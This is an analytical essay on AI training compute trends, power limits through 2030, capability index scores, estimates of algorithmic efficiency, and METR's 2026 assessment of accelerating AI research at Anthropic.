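*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that power will be the main constraint even if growth continues at its 2019 to 2025 rate. At that rate, the leading system of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could divide a run among several sites so that no single site needs that much power. Across all their sites, they already plan for more than 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports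 that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts of total data centre capacity.

### Can the trend last until 2030?

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the growth in compute, costs and power appears set to continue through 2030, but in its 2026 article on the companies' share of compute, it calls this growth unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the most explicit assumptions, with three paths for investment in the hardware used in the largest run. In the middle path, investment grows about 3× a year to $200 billion in 2030, and training compute grows 4.6× a year. In the conservative path, AI disappoints, companies finish the clusters they have started, and investment levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive path, investment reaches $1 trillion. Epoch AI lowered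 the investment in the middle and aggressive paths after finding that all the projected training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of power in 2030.

Investment has already exceeded, or nearly exceeded, the conservative path. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, including the buildings, and Colossus 2 has about twice New Carlisle's capacity. Computing power at the largest site is also above the projection. Colossus had 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, and growth of 2.5× a year would have raised that to 9 × 10^20 by November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 × 10^21. Computing power at the largest site now has to grow only 2.1× a year to reach the 2 × 10^22 projected for June 2030.

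The study projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. This forecast is harder to check because too few developers publish their training compute for anyone to count such models.

Even if the hardware arrives on time, it won't be enough to sustain growth of 5× a year. The 2030 machine, running for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4's training compute would require 1.4 × 10^30 by June 2030, about seven times as much. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic might halve the gap. To close the rest, a developer would need three or four such machines working on one run, which would cost $600 billion to $800 billion and require around 30 gigawatts of power.

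## How much of recent progress comes from compute

If training runs grow more slowly in the next few years, that will slow AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute. In 2018, Garfinkel inferred from the fast growth in compute that each unit of it brought poor returns, but he had no general measure of progress to check this against. Such a measure now exists, and in late 2026 Anthropic also let outsiders see some of its internal data.

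### The capability record

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models often go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, while the highest score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024.

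| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
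| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The last score comes from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, and a week later Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the record had risen 14 points a year from Fable 5's score, it would have been about 168 by November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures of capability by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the later data. For three of the measures, including the index, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives a model no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no speed-up. The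 three measures that showed a speed-up mostly test mathematics and programming, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

### What a point means

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the index. It assumes that a model with capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets the score

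score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where α depends on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and a model three units better scores 95. Software then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results, which for the paper meant 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Early and recent models have few useful tests in common, so the index compares them through a chain of models and tests that overlap.

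The equation does not fix the zero point or the size of the unit. The public index fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 apart in the paper's own units, so one of those units is about 24 points.

If the assumed curve has the right shape, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor whether the model starts at 110 or 150. The practical value of a point still varies along the scale. The paper found that a model's score predicts fairly well the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long people need for them. By its formula, each point lengthens those tasks by about 17 per cent, so a gain of six points a year makes them about 2.5 times as long each year, and a gain of 14 makes them almost nine times as long. The index behaves much like a logarithm, so steady gains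 in points can go with exponential growth in what models can do.

Scores at the top of the scale are the least certain. Few models do well on the newest tests, and according to the paper, its estimates of those tests' difficulty are probably too high. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154.0 in one version and 153.1 in a later one. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on a test with images, than their overall scores predicted.

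### Progress per doubling of compute

At 5× a year, training compute doubles about 2.3 times a year. Garfinkel's ratio is therefore 2.6 points per doubling for the older trend of 6 points a year and 6.0 for the newer trend of 14. By this measure, the return on compute has more than doubled since 2024. But if the largest run grows fivefold every year, the return per operation still falls, because the increase from 6 to 14 points a year offsets only about six months of that growth.

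This ratio credits compute with everything that better methods achieved. One way to separate the two is to compare models from the same generation, which a developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens and all its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion, so within each generation compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters:

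| Models compared | Growth in compute | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Here even the gain per doubling shrinks as models get larger. But the evidence is weak, because the 90 per cent intervals for the two largest models' scores overlap, and enlarging a model without adding training text isn't the best way to use extra compute.

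Still, the slopes give a rough estimate of how much larger runs can explain. Across the whole Llama 3.1 family, each doubling of compute added 2.4 points. At that rate, compute growing 5× a year would add 5.6 points a year, and at the lower slope of 1.4 it would add 3.2. Larger runs could therefore explain between half and nearly all of the older trend, but at most 40 per cent of the newer one. Most of the speed-up must have come from something else, and the obvious candidate is the spread of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

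### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard estimate of algorithmic efficiency in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law like Hoffmann's, modified to treat better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset by some percentage each year. They estimated that percentage from the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. They also found that larger runs had contributed more to the improvement in text prediction over this period than better methods had.

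*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used capability scores in place of loss and arrived at about 6× a year. An estimate of this kind depends on two slopes. If models trained with a fixed amount of compute gain m points a year, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth k points, then

yearly gain in efficiency = 10^(m ÷ k)

The formula divides by k in the exponent, so the result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 3.1 models gained 8 points per tenfold increase and the Llama 2 models 15.2. If models of a fixed size improve by 6 points a year, the formula gives 5.6× with the Llama 3.1 slope and 2.5× with the Llama 2 slope. At 14 points a year, it gives 56× and 8×. The choice of models and tests could therefore easily produce the difference between 3× and 6× a year.

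To see what these rates imply, take GPT-4 and Grok 4, which came out 28 months apart:

| | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 24× | 24× |
| Gain in efficiency over 28 months | 13× | 65× |
| Growth in effective compute | 310× | 1,560× |
| Share of the doublings due to compute | 55% | 43% |

Compute and algorithms each account for roughly half of the growth in effective compute. The calculation assumes that xAI's methods in 2025 were as good as expected from the trend, which nobody outside the company can check.

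Figures are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to match a given score falls after the first model reaches it. Aaron Scher argued for a very high rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

Such figures can vary widely depending on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 133.1 points and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took 6.4 times as much compute and scored lower, which implies an efficiency gain of at least 2.8× a year. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took 11.5 times as much and also scored lower. This implies a gain of more than 300× a year, mostly because Meta had used its compute less well.

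A more basic objection to using catch-up figures for the frontier is that followers can imitate stronger models and copy methods that have already worked, while a company trying to reach a new level can't. A high catch-up rate is therefore good evidence of how soon a capability will become cheap and widespread, but weak evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

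All these estimates treat efficiency as a single number that applies equally to small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work by Ho and Besiroglu's team implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took small modern models, removed the main innovations of those years and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other papers, they estimated that everything they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of 10, leaving at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

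They then repeated some of the comparisons at several sizes. For most innovations the saving hardly changed, but the saving from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network for text, with transformers grew with size, because a transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases.

If the old method's loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05 and the new one's as compute to the power of −0.06, the old method needs C^1.2 operations to match a new model trained with C. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.2, which grows about fourfold with every thousandfold increase in C. A researcher with a small budget might barely notice an improvement that a company with a very large one would find indispensable.

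Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest training runs and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the transformer. They concluded that algorithmic progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

This makes the division between compute and algorithms in the table above less meaningful. Part of the gain listed under algorithms was possible only because developers were also building larger runs. If runs had stopped growing in 2017, the transformer would have helped much less. However, the finding covers only models trained to predict text, in the years up to 2023, and it rests heavily on the transformer. It doesn't show that the methods of 2025 and 2026 depend on scale as much.

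### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They studied internal test scores, training compute and other data, and held about 15 interviews.

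METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its central measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

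METR ruled out only that the growth of training compute had sped up. Compute could still have been growing, and contributing as much to progress each year as before. Suppose that larger runs used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, say 5 points out of 10 a year. If the total rises to 19 points and larger runs still supply 5, the contribution from everything else has risen from 5 points to 14, or 2.8 times as much. The share due to larger runs has fallen from a half to about a quarter.

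Outsiders couldn't tell whether the jump in Anthropic's scores in the spring of 2026 came from an unusually large increase in training compute, but METR's access answers that question. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed such an increase among the possible causes. The price of the new model, Claude Mythos, suggested that it was about five times as large as its predecessor. An increase like that can't be repeated every few months, so if it had caused the jump, progress would have fallen back to its old pace afterwards.

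The size of the speed-up is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's older scores were too low. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may not extend beyond tasks that software can grade to messier work.

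Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check, based on only a few models. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 24.3 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. That is 1.9 times as fast, the same speed-up as METR's. But Sonnet 4.5 was about three points behind the best model of its day, so some of the later gain was catching up. The highest score from any company rose 14.8 points a year up to October 2025 and 21.8 points a year after that. A doubling is therefore a fair description of Anthropic's progress, but the field as a whole seems to have sped up by about half.

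Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers can check the scores against Epoch AI's, but they have to trust METR on training compute.

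### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

A month later, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the missing information. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models, in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. He thinks that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

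McCandlish clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In the replies, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

Even so, it seems very likely that Anthropic got better results than Grok 4 within about a year, using less than a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and has 146.9 points. Every 2026 Claude model that Epoch AI had scored by the end of July has at least 152, and some of those are very likely among the models below 10^26 FLOP. If so, the return on these final runs has held up per doubling of compute and also risen per operation, which is the opposite of what the sceptics expected.

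Differences between companies, rather than between years, may explain part of the gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he can't see their data. Grok 4 may be a poor example of what 5 × 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2025.

Kaplan's figures also show that capability is only loosely related to pre-training loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the index, which doesn't exactly match Epoch AI's public scores. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores are 10.5 points apart.

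In 2026 pre-training improved much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a bent line to the OpenAI data. The loss, which OpenAI measured on its own program code, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The index didn't speed up nearly as much. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute these models took, so we can't tell from its data how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. At Anthropic, the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November, and an unreleased model had reached 0.225. If Anthropic's training runs stayed near 10^26 FLOP, most of the fall must have come from better methods and data, but Kaplan gave no compute figures for individual models.

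### Compute as an input to research

Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Final training runs use only a small part of that compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An algorithm that makes the final run cheaper may have taken thousands of experiments to find, and the model's training compute doesn't include them.

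This matters for how one reads METR's report. METR guessed that AI systems helping with research caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli objects that faster researchers need more computing to test their ideas, so a company whose staff become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

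pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI systems. Doubling the pace of progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and compute accounts for 45 per cent of the speed-up. Multiplying labour's remaining 55 per cent by METR's 80 per cent gives AI labour about 44 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli also puts AI labour's share below half.

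The formula also suggests that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or that something else holds them back. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the formula, 12 times the labour with the same research compute would make progress almost four times as fast, but METR measured a twofold speedup.

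The formula is also hard to reconcile with the years before October 2025, when METR treats the pace of progress as roughly constant. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4× a year since 2023. If research compute grew at that rate, it alone would have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.9 every year, including those years. The simplest explanation is that new improvements keep getting harder to find, so a company needs ever more compute just to maintain its pace. Research compute would then have to grow faster than it used to in order to explain a speed-up. It may have done so, since the nearly $10 billion of the third quarter is more than twice the quarterly average of the first half of the year. But these sums include the cost of serving customers, and they may not cover exactly the same items.

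The sceptics' case looks much stronger when progress is compared with everything a company spends, rather than with the cost of final runs. Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast in a year when its spending on compute, if it followed its trend, quadrupled. Each dollar of compute therefore bought about half as much progress as a year earlier. This slightly understates the return, because some of the spending served customers and brought in revenue, but it is hard to dispute that progress per dollar fell.

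In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what this dependence would mean if growth in compute slowed. They used METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete. They assumed that this length depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because companies spend compute on research. Both compute and task length had grown at steady exponential rates since 2019. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of task length must be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

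Suppose that compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so that effective compute grows 15×, and that growth in compute then falls to 2× a year. In the model, growth in efficiency also slows, to 1.6× a year, so effective compute grows only 3.2× a year, rather than the 6× it would if efficiency kept growing at 3×. Measured on a logarithmic scale, progress falls to 43 per cent of its former pace rather than 66 per cent. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that models able to do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability could arrive seven years later than they would if the trend simply continued.

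They left out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without more hardware. That omission looks serious in light of METR's findings a year later, because Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. But if Tadepalli is right, much of the missing input was research compute, and a slowdown in companies' total computing would still slow progress considerably. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it said its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted the details.
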